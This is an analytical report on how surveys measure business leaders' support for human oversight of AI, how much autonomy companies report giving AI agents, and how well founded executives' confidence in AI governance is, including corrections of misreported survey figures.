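People without a firm view often pick a side when a question offers no middle answer. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, offering one typically increased the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points. The balance between the two sides usually changed much less.

The effect on the total still matters for a published headline, because Workday counts leaders who chose 3 on the five-point scale among the 30% who did not agree, along with those who opposed oversight. Some who chose 3 may have thought that the right amount of human control depends on the application, which is a reasonable answer to a general statement.

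Offering a "don't know" option can also change the results. Schuman and Presser asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that almost nobody had heard of. About 30% gave an opinion when the question did not offer that option. The share fell to about 10% when the question explicitly let them say that they had no opinion.

Most managers will have some opinion on human oversight, which is easier to picture than an obscure trade bill. They are more likely to answer without a real opinion when judging how other companies use AI, since most respondents to Workday's 2023 survey admitted gaps in their own knowledge. Almost nobody in that survey chose "don't know" when asked what stage their own organisation had reached. But managers can be expected to know that about their employer, so the result does not show how many would have chosen "don't know" on a question about ethics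 in business generally.

### Social desirability and list experiments

An executive who privately thinks AI can make significant decisions alone may not want to say so in a survey. A **list experiment** can estimate how many people hold an embarrassing view without revealing who they are.

The method works as follows:

1. Researchers divide the respondents at random into two groups.
2. One group sees a short list of harmless statements, and each person says how many apply to them, without saying which.
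3. The other group sees the same list with the sensitive statement added.
4. The researchers subtract the first group's average from the second group's. The difference estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens used this method in a 1997 study of racial attitudes in the American South. They gave white respondents a list of things that might make people angry, such as higher petrol taxes and million-dollar contracts for athletes. White southerners who saw the basic list said that an average of 1.95 items angered them. The average was 2.37 among those whose list also included a black family moving in next door. The difference of 0.42 implies that the extra item angered 42% of white southerners.

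For AI, the sensitive statement could be "AI can make significant decisions without a person checking them." If the averages were 1.40 without this statement and 1.58 with it, an estimated 18% of executives would hold the view. If only 7% admitted to it when asked directly, the other 11% would presumably be hiding it.

A survey of 1,000 people could barely detect this. If the answers in each group of 500 have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 0.9, the margin of error for the difference is

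1.96 × 0.9 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. Even with 4,000 respondents, it would be between 5 and 6 points. The method also assumes that the extra statement does not change how people answer the others, and that nobody lies about the total.

Social desirability may matter less in surveys like Workday's than in interviews. Allyson Holbrook and Jon Krosnick studied Americans who claim to have voted when they did not. A list experiment produced a significantly lower estimate of turnout than a direct question in a telephone survey, but made no significant difference in eight internet surveys. People seem more willing to admit to something embarrassing when no interviewer is listening, and Vanson Bourne collected the answers to Workday's survey online. Executives may still worry that the sponsor could identify them, or want to think of themselves as responsible.

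### What managers read before they answer

Text that comes before a question can also affect the answers. FT Longitude's questionnaire asked respondents to imagine four futures. In one, called "decline and collapse", an employer's AI has made biased decisions about promotion and hiring, employees sue, and workers at various companies go on strike over AI. Someone who had just read this might be more likely to want human control of AI. Workday's report does not give the order of the questions, so it is unclear whether the scenarios came first.

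In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested how reading about AI regulation affects managers. An earlier version, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), describes the method in detail. The researchers recruited participants through an online panel in August 2019 and kept 1,245 of the 2,610 responses. They excluded people who were not managers, worked at businesses with fewer than 50 employees, said they had paid little attention or finished implausibly fast. The remaining managers worked in healthcare, retail or transport.

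All the managers first read a paragraph about the spread of AI. The control group then read that businesses need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. Each of the other four groups read about a different kind of regulation:

- a proposed American law that would make firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the approach of the federal agency responsible for their industry
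- existing law, under which companies may be liable for harm their AI causes
- California's privacy law.

The control text also raised ethical issues, so the experiment measured only the added effect of mentioning regulation. Managers rated the importance of five ethical issues and said in how many business processes, from zero to ten or more, they would adopt AI the following year.

All four texts about regulation made managers attach more importance to safety. The texts on existing law and on privacy law did the same for privacy, and the text on agencies did so for bias and transparency. None raised concern about layoffs. Lee and colleagues found significant effects in eight of 20 comparisons (four texts and five issues), when one would expect about one by chance alone.

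The same texts made managers more cautious about using AI. Managers planned to adopt it in an average of 3.4 processes, and reading about the proposed law reduced this by 0.55, or about 16%. The reminder of existing law had a slightly larger effect. The text on agencies had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, and the effect of the privacy text was clear only after the researchers adjusted for differences between managers and firms. The study measured managers' intentions, not what they went on to do, according to *Brookings' How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the researchers.

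Managers who read about the proposed law would also put 3 percentage points more of an AI budget into developing strategy, and less into training employees and buying AI software. Their concern about ethics thus came with less planned spending on some other priorities.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) used short videos instead of text. Yong Suk Lee worked on both this study and the regulation experiment. In November 2025, the team recruited almost 2,000 managers through the online panel Prolific, half in the United States and half in the UK. All supervised at least one employee, so the sample included team leaders as well as executives.

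The researchers randomly assigned each manager to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. Forty percent saw general facts about AI companies, 30% saw evidence that AI raises productivity, and 30% saw evidence that it displaces workers. Afterwards, the managers said whether they would expand AI use in their team, whether they would argue for it within their company, and how they expected staff numbers to change.

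The video on job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group. Their planned staff numbers also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations. They became more cautious about both AI and staffing, rather than planning to replace people with AI.

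The productivity video had no significant effect on average, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. More than 70% of the managers had a positive view of AI before watching, so they probably learned little from the video. But among managers whose teams seldom used AI, it raised willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, is unlikely to explain these results. Merritt and colleagues asked managers how likely they were to increase AI use and how likely they were to reduce it, then reversed the scores for the second kind of question, so someone who gave high answers to everything would have scored near the middle of the scale. Managers were also randomly assigned to the three groups, so those who tend to agree should be equally common in each.

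All three videos had the same narrator and a similar tone, so information can have this effect without coming from a rival or a critic. Tone alone may matter less than expected. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 American adults who had read articles about AI. Some articles described AI in human terms, such as thinking and making decisions, while others gave the same information in mechanical language. The wording had little or no effect on readers' views, including whether they expected humans to lose control of AI. Separate articles warning of severe dangers changed opinions substantially.

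These experiments suggest that a survey sponsor could influence support for oversight more by describing an AI failure before the question than by changing the question's words. This is an inference, because support for human oversight was not a main outcome in either study of managers, and Hou and colleagues surveyed the public.

### Three versions of the 93% question

A clearer survey would separate the opinions that Workday's question combines. Each version below asks about something different.

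| Version | Possible wording | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Which is closer to your view: a person should be able to reverse any AI decision about an employee, or some of these decisions can be final without that? | What leaders think companies should do |
| Trade-off | AI pays invoices within an hour and gets 20 in 1,000 wrong. If a person approves each one first, payment takes two days and 10 in 1,000 are wrong. Which would you choose for your company? | How much speed leaders would give up for fewer errors |
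| Specific decision | At your company, should AI be able to reject a job applicant before a person has read the application? | Whether leaders want prior approval for that decision |

All three should offer a "no opinion" option, and the survey should randomize the order of the answers so that neither side benefits from coming first.

The principle version is closest to the question that produced the 93% figure. It would show whether nearly all respondents still support oversight when they can choose a reasonable alternative, and it replaces "involved" and "assist" with a power that a person either has or lacks. The answers would still be weak evidence of what leaders would do when review is slow or expensive.

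The trade-off version is more useful if the survey varies the delay at random between respondents. Suppose that 90% choose human approval when it takes two hours, 60% when it takes two days and 20% when it takes two weeks. A single figure for support would be meaningless without the delay. The results would also show roughly how long most leaders are willing to wait.

The specific version removes the need to guess what counts as significant, but it covers only one decision. A survey would need a series of specific questions about decisions with different stakes and different chances of correcting a mistake. Even "financial decisions" is a broad category that could include both reordering printer paper and buying a competitor. UNLEASH's *7 in 10 leaders think agentic AI will drive financial success* (2025) reports that 40% of leaders in a later Workday survey thought AI agents should make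 financial decisions.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the wording of a question to executives about human oversight. Such an experiment would not need an unusually large survey. If Vanson Bourne had split its 1,000 respondents equally between three wordings, and support was around 70%, a difference of more than about 7 percentage points between any two wordings would have been unlikely to be due to chance.

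## What leaders say they let AI do without human approval

In Workday's 2023 study, 93% of managers called human oversight important, but that doesn't show what they let AI do at their own companies. Several surveys from late 2025 and 2026 covered this directly, though the practices are self-reported. The results seem to conflict at first. In one survey, 5% of leaders said they let AI agents make high-stakes decisions without human review. In another, more than half of managers said their AI can work without routine review or approval.

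### High-stakes decisions

Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 950 American business leaders in February and March 2026 for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). In the survey, 5% said they let AI agents carry out high-stakes decisions with no human review, while 60% said they confine agents to automating moderate-risk tasks. The respondents were top executives or their direct reports in ten industries. Only 13 were chief executives or managing partners, and the rest worked in operations, finance or IT.

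Recamara, in *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, reports that 95% of organisations do not let AI agents make high-stakes decisions alone. This follows from the 5% that do, but the 95% may include organisations that have no agents. Grant Thornton found that nearly three in four organisations were piloting, scaling or running agents, so just over a quarter were not. If the 5% covers the whole sample, about 7% of the organisations with agents let them act alone when the stakes are high.

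The share was also small in a second survey, by the analyst firm HFS Research (2026). The firm asked 505 executives at Global 2000 companies (among the world's largest) how their AI operates, and 7% said they run AI with high autonomy in critical workflows.

Neither Grant Thornton figure shows whether a person reviews the moderate-risk tasks, where small errors can add up. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, each for $200, and gets 2% of them wrong. No single refund is a high-stakes decision, but over 250 working days the errors total $1 million.

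KPMG, which sells audit, tax and advisory services, surveyed leaders at American organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more in the fourth quarter of 2025. Its *AI at Scale* (2026) reports that 60% restrict AI agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half use human-in-the-loop controls in high-risk workflows. KPMG gives the sample as 130 leaders, but the counts in its data tables add up to 305. If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 8 points with 130 respondents and 5.5 points with 305.

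Limiting the data an agent can use is different from limiting the decisions it can make, since an agent with no access to payroll records could still send a customer the wrong contract. KPMG's item on high-risk workflows is closer to Grant Thornton's question. More than half of KPMG's respondents did not report that control, but only 26% had deployed agents at all, so those without the control were not necessarily letting agents act alone.

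If these percentages all cover the full sample, at least 34% of respondents (60 − 26) restrict the data access of agents they have not deployed. These respondents must be describing pilots or rules for future agents. A company may relax such rules once it depends on agents for daily work.

The 26% was down from 42% in the previous quarter. KPMG suggests that leaders have adopted a more demanding definition of an agent. A company that no longer calls its software an agent may also leave it out when answering questions about controls on agents.

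### Everyday work

The technology consultancy Avanade had Vanson Bourne, the firm behind Workday's 2023 study, survey 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They worked in seven sectors across North America, EMEA, and Asia-Pacific and Japan. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, gives the share who said that the AI their teams use can act on its own:

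| Type of AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Conversational AI and virtual agents | 59% |
| Predictive analytics and machine learning | 56% |
| Robotic process automation | 56% |
| Natural language processing | 56% |
| Standalone tools that generate text or code | 54% |

Each percentage combines two answers: that the AI can act within defined rules without routine review, and that it can finish whole processes without human approval. A manager who gave the first answer may have written the rules, may receive alerts about unusual events and may check a sample of the output every week, which would be a form of human-on-the-loop oversight. The combined figures therefore do not show how many companies have no oversight.

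The figures also don't show how much is at stake. Robotic process automation is software that repeats fixed steps, such as copying invoice details from one program to another. Companies install it so that nobody has to approve each step, so it is unsurprising that it sometimes runs without approval. The figure for predictive analytics was also 56%, though its uses range from forecasting sales to scoring loan applicants.

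Many of the managers who reported this autonomy must also have been dissatisfied with how their companies control it. Of all respondents, 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, and 45% believed their people use AI output without checking whether it is accurate or suitable. 87% also wanted AI projects to be authorised faster. Respondents could consistently want both better control and faster authorisation if the present process is slow and poor at finding problems.

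Zapier's survey separates the levels of approval more clearly. Zapier sells software that connects AI agents to other programs, including a feature that pauses a task until a person approves it. The research firm Centiment surveyed 518 American directors, vice-presidents and top executives for Zapier in the first week of July 2026. All worked at companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports how their companies handle AI actions:

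| Company's approach | Share |
|---|---|
| Humans approve every action they can feasibly review | 26% |
| Humans approve most actions | 29% |
| AI acts alone on most tasks, and humans step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| AI acts alone, with no human approval | 15% |

The 45% in the headline is the sum of the last two rows. The first three rows add up to 85% with some human approval or oversight, a figure Gillespie also gives. In the first two rows, a majority (55%) approve most or all actions. The survey excluded companies without a written policy, which may well supervise AI less.

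Most executives were also comfortable with AI updating a customer record (79%) or scheduling a meeting with someone outside the company (72%) without telling them first. Fewer were comfortable with it posting to the company's social media account (61%) or approving a budget item under $1,000 (60%). The share for the budget item is about 20 points lower than for the customer record, but it is still a majority, so it does not support Gillespie's conclusion that most executives want a human involved once AI touches the budget.

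Companies define high stakes in different ways. In the Zapier survey, 66% base their approval rules on regulation, 52% on whether someone can undo the action, and 49% on its dollar value or effect on the business. The same action can need approval under one rule but not another. For example, a social media post costs nothing, so a spending limit wouldn't block it. But customers may see the post before the company can delete it, so a rule based on reversibility would require a person's approval.

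Company rules can also be stricter than executives' own views. Of the executives, 49% personally trusted AI to make most decisions without human review, and 85% worked at companies with some approval or oversight. At least 34% (49 + 85 − 100) were therefore in both groups.

In the Zapier survey, 38% of executives said that using AI without human review had harmed their company, most often through time spent correcting or redoing work. Yet executives whose companies had had problems with AI were more likely to think their workplace had too much oversight of it (49%, compared with 9% at other companies). Gillespie suggests that reviewers may be approving work they have no time to check, or that companies that watch AI closely notice more of its failures. Another possible explanation is that companies added checks after something went wrong.

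Gillespie also argues that companies that require human approval wherever feasible get no better output than those that intervene only when the stakes are high. The article contains no comparison of their output, and a company that sells selective approval has an interest in the claim.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, put a similar question to more than 3,400 professionals in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and related fields (ISACA, 2026). These respondents do not run companies but often have to check them. Of them, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they are carried out, and 26% said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards. Another 11% said humans step in only when alerted to a possible problem, and 20% did not know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

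ISACA presents this as evidence that many AI actions take place without human oversight. But 73% of respondents described some human role, if later review and intervention after an alert are counted as forms of human on the loop. The 20% who did not know are more worrying, because many of them audit or secure their organisation's systems. Excluding this 20% raises the share reporting prior approval of most actions from 36% to 45%, which is still below the 55% in Zapier's survey. The remaining gap may exist because executives describe the official rule while auditors describe what they have seen, or because Zapier's figure covers only companies with a policy.

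### How 34% became 66%

Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI, commissioned the Harris Poll to survey 900 chief executives of companies with annual revenue above $500 million in February 2026. The companies were in the United States, the UK, France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Dataiku's press release on the survey, *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), reports that 34% will not allow AI to make decisions without human approval, and that 51% require human approval for business-critical decisions.

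Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs* reports that 66% of chief executives let AI make business decisions autonomously, a figure the site evidently got by subtracting the 34% from 100%. The site also says the 34% require human approval for all business-critical AI decisions, although Dataiku's release uses "business-critical" for the 51%.

The release does not include the question, but Dataiku's blog comes closer to the original answer, describing the 34% as chief executives who operate under a model in which AI recommends and humans approve. That sounds like one option from a list. *Beyond Adoption*, a marketing summary from Agile Brand Guide, includes the 34% in the 51%, which would make sense if another 17% chose a different option that also kept humans involved.

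Subtraction works for a yes-or-no question but can give a badly wrong result for a list of answers. The answers below are invented, except for the first answer's 34% and the first two answers' combined 51%.

| Invented list of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| AI recommends and a human approves | 34% |
| AI handles routine decisions, and a human approves business-critical ones | 17% |
| AI supplies information and humans make the decisions | 24% |
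| AI acts and a human monitors it | 15% |
| AI acts alone | 6% |
| Not sure | 4% |

In this example, 66% of chief executives did not choose the first answer, but only 6% let AI act with no human role. Another 24% do not let AI make any decisions, so they are stricter than the group Tech Observer counted as requiring approval.

The 66% also conflicts with Dataiku's other result, however the question was worded. If 51% require human approval for business-critical decisions, at most 49% can let AI make those decisions without it, and fewer if some of that 49% use AI only for information.

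TechRadar's *'CEOs are staking their jobs on AI'* made a different mistake, reporting that half of critical business decisions require human approval. Dataiku counted chief executives, not decisions. If one company makes 10 critical decisions a year with AI and a human approves all of them, while another makes 90 and a human approves none, then half of the chief executives require approval but a human approves only 10% of the decisions.

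### Whether the surveys conflict

The results are easier to compare when arranged by what is at stake and what the human does.

| Stakes | Survey | What respondents report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Grant Thornton | Agents may execute decisions without human review | 5% |
| High | HFS Research | AI has high autonomy in critical workflows | 7% |
| High | KPMG | Human in the loop in high-risk workflows | nearly half |
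| High | Dataiku | Human approval for business-critical decisions | 51% |
| Mixed | Zapier | Humans approve most or all actions | 55% |
| Mixed | ISACA | Humans approve most actions before execution | 36% |
| Mixed | ISACA | Humans review a selection afterwards or respond to alerts | 37% |
| Mixed | Avanade | AI needs no routine review, or no approval | 54–59% |
| Low | Zapier | AI may update a customer record without notice | 79% |

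For high-stakes decisions, survey results depend on whether leaders are asked if AI may act alone or if a human must approve. Only 5% to 7% report that AI may act alone or does so, but only about half report that a human must approve. More than 40% report neither. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but the group is too large to ignore. Some of these leaders have no agents, and some use AI only for advice. Others may rely on monitoring or may never have set a rule. Grant Thornton's 95% figure therefore does not mean that a person approves every high-stakes AI decision at 95% of companies.

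Most of the remaining results are consistent with each other if companies require human approval when the stakes are high and either monitor the rest or leave it unchecked. Managers in Avanade's survey can say that their chatbots answer customers without review, and leaders in Grant Thornton's can say that agents may not close a factory, without contradicting each other.

*Bounded Autonomy*, by the software review site G2, reports that 77% of its survey respondents keep sensitive work "assistive-only" with mandatory human approval, and that 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 19% (77 + 42 − 100) do both. G2 wrote the piece as advice to software sellers, so it is weaker evidence than the larger surveys.

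In Zapier's survey, 30% of executives said their companies require human approval only for high-stakes actions. No other survey here offered that answer, and 30% is too few to call it the position of most companies. The 29% whose companies require approval for most actions may also be sorting by stakes, with fewer exceptions. Together, these two groups make up 59% of executives, a majority whose companies appear to treat some actions differently from others, though they disagree about how many need approval. The other 41% reported a single rule for all actions, with 26% requiring approval wherever possible and 15% requiring none.

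That 15% is harder to reconcile with Grant Thornton's 5%. Random samples of these sizes would not differ so much by chance. Zapier asked about all work done with AI, so a company whose AI only sorts emails could be among the 15% without letting AI make any high-stakes decisions. Zapier also ran its survey about four months later and included smaller companies. Researchers would have to ask the same executives about both kinds of work to find out how many companies let AI make important decisions alone.

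### Executives who trust AI over their own judgment

Human approval can prevent a bad decision only if the approver is willing to disagree with the AI. A survey by Charter, a workplace research and media company, suggests that many executives would hesitate to do so. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who used AI at work and whose employers had at least 100 employees.

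| Group | Respondents | Trust AI more than their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Individual contributors | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Individual contributors are employees who do not manage others. Charter's executives included vice-presidents, owners and founders as well as top management. If the samples were random, the margin of error would be about 4 points for executives and 1 point for individual contributors. The difference between those two groups is therefore much larger than chance would explain, but the 2-point difference between executives and managers could be due to chance.

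Suppose AI recommends dropping a supplier and the finance director thinks this is a mistake. A director who trusts their own judgment more will probably reject the recommendation or ask for an explanation. One who trusts the AI more may approve it despite the doubt, and the company's records will still show human approval. If a third of the executives who approve AI decisions trust AI over their own judgment, the approvals that leaders report provide less protection than they appear to.

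In further Charter results reported in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. But executives were also 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted, and fact-checking does not stop a bad decision if the reviewer doesn't act on the result. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, attributes executives' greater use of doubtful output to their being less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

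In an August 2025 Harris Poll survey of more than 800 senior data executives, Dataiku found that only 19% always require AI agents to "show their work" before approval. When an agent doesn't, the reviewer may see its recommendation but not the data or assumptions behind it, which makes it harder to justify overruling the AI.

An earlier survey by the software company SAP found that 44% of executives defer to AI's reasoning over their own insights, and that 38% trust it to make business decisions for them, as Fortune (2025) reported. SAP sells AI to businesses and asked a different question from Charter's, so Charter's lower 2026 figure does not show that trust has fallen.

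Charter's survey measured how much people say they trust AI. As Peck points out, it did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice in important decisions. The sample excluded people who do not use AI at work, and the executives who answered may not be the people who review AI decisions at their companies. Many reviewers may be junior employees, who in this survey were half as likely to put AI's judgment above their own.

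Rank may not explain the difference either. Elliott notes that executives often need summaries and general answers, which AI does well, while other workers deal with specific problems, where its weaknesses are easier to see. Each group could be judging AI sensibly by the work it knows. An executive's trust would then be a problem mainly when they approve a decision that depends on the details of those specific problems.

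Trusting AI over oneself is sometimes reasonable. If AI predicts late deliveries correctly 90% of the time and a manager does so 75% of the time, the manager will make fewer errors by always deferring to it than by overruling it on instinct. A manager who could tell when the AI was wrong would do better still, but Charter did not test whether executives can do this.

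## What confidence in ethical AI measures, and how well founded it is

Executives in Charter's survey said how much they trust AI itself. In surveys on ethical AI, respondents judge companies instead, and their answers depend heavily on which companies and which abilities the question covers.

### What leaders are asked to be confident about

In Workday's 2023 study, 29% of managers were "very confident" that businesses in general were applying AI ethically. Managers have never seen most of these businesses from the inside, so they probably judge them from news reports, suppliers and acquaintances. A scandal at one well-known firm could lower the figure even if nothing had changed at the others.

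In its next study, Workday asked leaders about their own organisations and reports that 62% were confident theirs would ensure that AI is implemented in a responsible and trustworthy way. Leaders answered on a scale from 1 (not confident at all) to 5 (extremely confident), and 17% chose 1 or 2. Workday does not state which answers make up the 62%, but elsewhere in the report it counts 4 and 5 as favourable. If it did so here, 21% chose 3.

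These leaders know the company they are judging but are also partly responsible for it. The statement is about what the organisation will do, which may be easier to endorse than a claim about what it has done. Similarly, in the 2023 study, more managers were very confident about how things would be in five years than about the present.

Grant Thornton asked leaders whether their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days, and 78% lacked strong confidence that it could. An auditor looks for evidence, such as records of who approved a system and who answers for its decisions. A company could therefore fail because of poor records even if it treats job applicants fairly, or pass with excellent records and a hiring system that many people would consider unfair. Grant Thornton's report does not name an audit standard, so respondents had to imagine how strict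 the auditor would be.

In the ISACA poll of audit, security and privacy professionals, 43% were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. The question was about what happens after a failure, and the people answering it might have to do the investigating. In the same poll, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought it would take up to an hour and 7% thought it would take longer. The two results are compatible, since the 39% who gave a time could all be among the 43% who were confident.

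None of these questions measures whether a company uses AI ethically. The audit and incident questions have the advantage that events could prove the respondent wrong.

### How the cut-off changes the figure

The cut-off is the lowest answer that a survey counts as confident. Its effect is easiest to see when a sponsor publishes all the answers, as in Gartner's *CIO Strategies and Challenges in Operationalizing AI* (2026). Gartner, a research and advisory firm, asked chief information officers how confident they were in their organisation's ability to manage and govern AI. Of those asked, 9% were very confident, 48% somewhat confident and 23% neutral, while 20% had low confidence. The confident share is therefore 9% if only "very confident" counts (the top-box share) and 57% if "somewhat confident" counts too (the top-two-box share).

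IBM, which sells technology and consulting services, reports that 11% of 2,000 senior technology executives felt completely prepared for the number of AI agents they expected to deploy in the next year (IBM, 2026). Feeling "completely" prepared is a demanding cut-off.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2026 | Own organisation's ability to govern AI | Very confident | 9% |
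| IBM, 2026 | Own organisation's readiness for more agents | Completely prepared | 11% |
| Grant Thornton, 2026 | Passing a governance audit in 90 days | Strong confidence | 22% |
| Workday, 2023 | Ethical use of AI by businesses in general | Very confident | 29% |
| ISACA, 2026 | Explaining a serious AI incident | Completely or fairly confident | 43% |
| Gartner, 2026 | Own organisation's ability to govern AI | Very or somewhat confident | 57% |
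| Workday, 2024 | Own organisation's responsible use of AI | Probably 4 or 5 out of 5 | 62% |

Every figure that counts only the strongest answer is below 30%, and every figure that combines two answers is above 40%, even though the surveys asked different people about different things.

Confidence probably also depends on what respondents are asked to judge, but these surveys can't show how much. ISACA's 43% is 19 points below Workday's 62%, and both figures seem to combine two answer options. The gap could exist because explaining an incident to a regulator is harder than having good intentions. It could also exist because ISACA surveyed people whose job is to look for problems.

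### Whether leaders rate their own company above others

The two Workday studies seem to show that leaders trust their own company (62%) much more than companies in general (29%). Psychologists would expect such a difference because of **self-enhancement**, the tendency to judge oneself more favourably than the facts justify. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93% of American students and 69% of Swedish students placed themselves in the more skilful half of drivers in their group, though only half of any group can belong there. In 2020, Ethan Zell and colleagues combined the results of 124 articles and found the same tendency across many traits and abilities.

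The tendency to rate oneself above average can reverse when a task feels difficult. Justin Kruger showed in 1999 that people tend to rate themselves below average at skills such as juggling and computer programming. They seem to focus on their own difficulties and forget that others have them too. A leader who has struggled to govern AI might assume competitors are managing better.

The Workday studies cannot settle which of these effects is at work. The 29% counts one answer, while the 62% probably counts two, so the same set of opinions could produce both. Suppose that leaders held identical views of their own company and of business in general, and answered on a five-point scale as follows:

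| Answer | Invented share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 29% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

The same set of answers could produce all three Workday figures. Counting only the top answer would give the 29% from 2023. Counting the top two would give the 62% from its next study, and counting the bottom two would give that study's 17%. The headline figures would then differ by 33 points even if no leader rated their own company higher than the rest.

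The samples and the periods differed too, and "ethically" may be a harder standard to meet than "in a responsible and trustworthy way".

Comparing only the strongest answers makes leaders appear more confident in businesses in general than in their own organisations. The strongest answer was chosen by 29% of respondents for businesses in general, but by only 9% to 22% for their own organisation's ability to govern AI, pass an audit and be ready for agents. The questions about respondents' own organisations set specific and difficult tests, so the lower figures are not evidence of modesty. They do show that the choice of figures can easily create or remove an apparent preference for one's own firm.

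A proper test would ask the same leaders about their own company and about similar companies, with the same wording, scale and period, and randomise the question order. Even then, leaders who rated their own company higher would not always be wrong. All respondents in both Workday studies worked at organisations with at least 500 employees, which may govern AI better than the small firms they have in mind when they think of "businesses". Leaders also know about safeguards at their own company that outsiders can't see. Self-enhancement would be the more likely explanation if leaders of comparable firms each placed their own in the top half, as Svenson's students did.

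EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports that 63% of 975 top executives thought their views of AI were well aligned with those of consumers. In a separate EY survey, however, 58% of consumers worried that organisations fail to hold themselves accountable for negative uses of AI, compared with 23% of executives. The two groups were much closer on the benefits, with 63% of consumers and 57% of executives seeing value in using AI for routine tasks. Executives seem to have misjudged how worried consumers are, but these figures don't show whether they also misjudged their own companies, because consumers may worry too much.

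### What executives know about controls

Between July and September 2025, EY ran a second wave of this survey and collected another 975 responses from top executives with some responsibility for AI. They worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, in 21 countries. This wave tested the executives' knowledge by asking them to match appropriate controls to five AI-related risks. A control is a safeguard against a particular risk, such as testing a hiring system for bias before using it.

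EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* reports that 12% of executives matched all five correctly. The press release, EY's *companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025), reports less precisely that "on average" 12% answered correctly. Readers could easily misread this as meaning that executives were right 12% of the time. The share of correct answers would have been 12% only if everyone else had got all five wrong. If everyone else had got four right, it would have been 82%.

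EY did not publish the answer options, so the score expected from guessing is unknown, but a perfect score by luck would be rare in any case. With four options per risk and one correct answer, a guesser would get all five right about 0.1% of the time (1/4⁵). That rises to about 3% with two options per risk, and would be about 0.8% if the task was to pair five controls with five risks (120 possible arrangements).

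A rough calculation gives a better idea of what executives knew. If everyone in a role had the same chance q of matching each risk correctly, and the five answers were independent, the share with a perfect score would be q⁵. The last column below gives the q that fits each of EY's results.

| Role | All five correct | Implied accuracy per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chief information and technology officers | about 25% | 76% |
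| Chief AI and digital officers | 15% | 68% |
| All executives | 12% | 65% |
| Chief risk officers | 11% | 64% |
| Chief executives and chief operating officers | 6% | 57% |
| Chief marketing officers | 3% | 50% |

True accuracy would be lower if some people in a role knew much more than others. Still, an executive who gets about two in three right partly understands AI controls, so the result is less alarming than it seems from the 12% figure.

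EY points out that chief risk officers scored one point below average, at 11%, although managing risk is their job. If the sample was split evenly across ten roles, it included about 98 chief risk officers, and the margin of error on their score would be about 6 points. The difference is therefore too small to be meaningful. It is more telling that they did not clearly outperform executives with no special training in risk.

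EY also reports that companies with AI losses above $10 million had on average 4.5 of ten correct controls in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that lost $1 million or less. It attributes this to executives' lack of knowledge. But EY compared losses with controls, not with executives' test scores, and a larger company can lose more money from the same mistake.

EY has not reported how confident the high and low scorers were, so readers cannot test whether that confidence is well founded. In the first wave, 56% of executives said they were familiar with the risks of AI agents. That is far more than the 12% who answered all five questions correctly, but claiming familiarity with a subject is much easier than getting a perfect score on it.

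A chief executive can also have good reason for confidence without knowing the answers, if someone competent handles the matter and reports honestly. But about three quarters of the technology chiefs, the group that did best, made at least one mistake, which weakens this defence.

### Managers' ratings compared with independent scores

Economists have compared managers' opinions of their own firms with an outside assessment, though the subject was general management, not AI. In the World Management Survey, trained interviewers telephone managers, ask open questions about 18 practices, such as setting targets and dealing with poor performance, and score each practice from 1 to 5 against a fixed guide. The managers don't know about the scoring, and the interviewers don't know how well the firm is doing financially.

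At the end of the interview, the interviewer asks managers to rate how well managed their firm is on a scale of 1 to 10, excluding themselves. Most rate it above average. Raffaella Sadun, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen report in *Why Do We Undervalue Competent Management?* (Harvard Business Review, 2017) that these ratings did not correlate with the interview scores or with the firms' performance.

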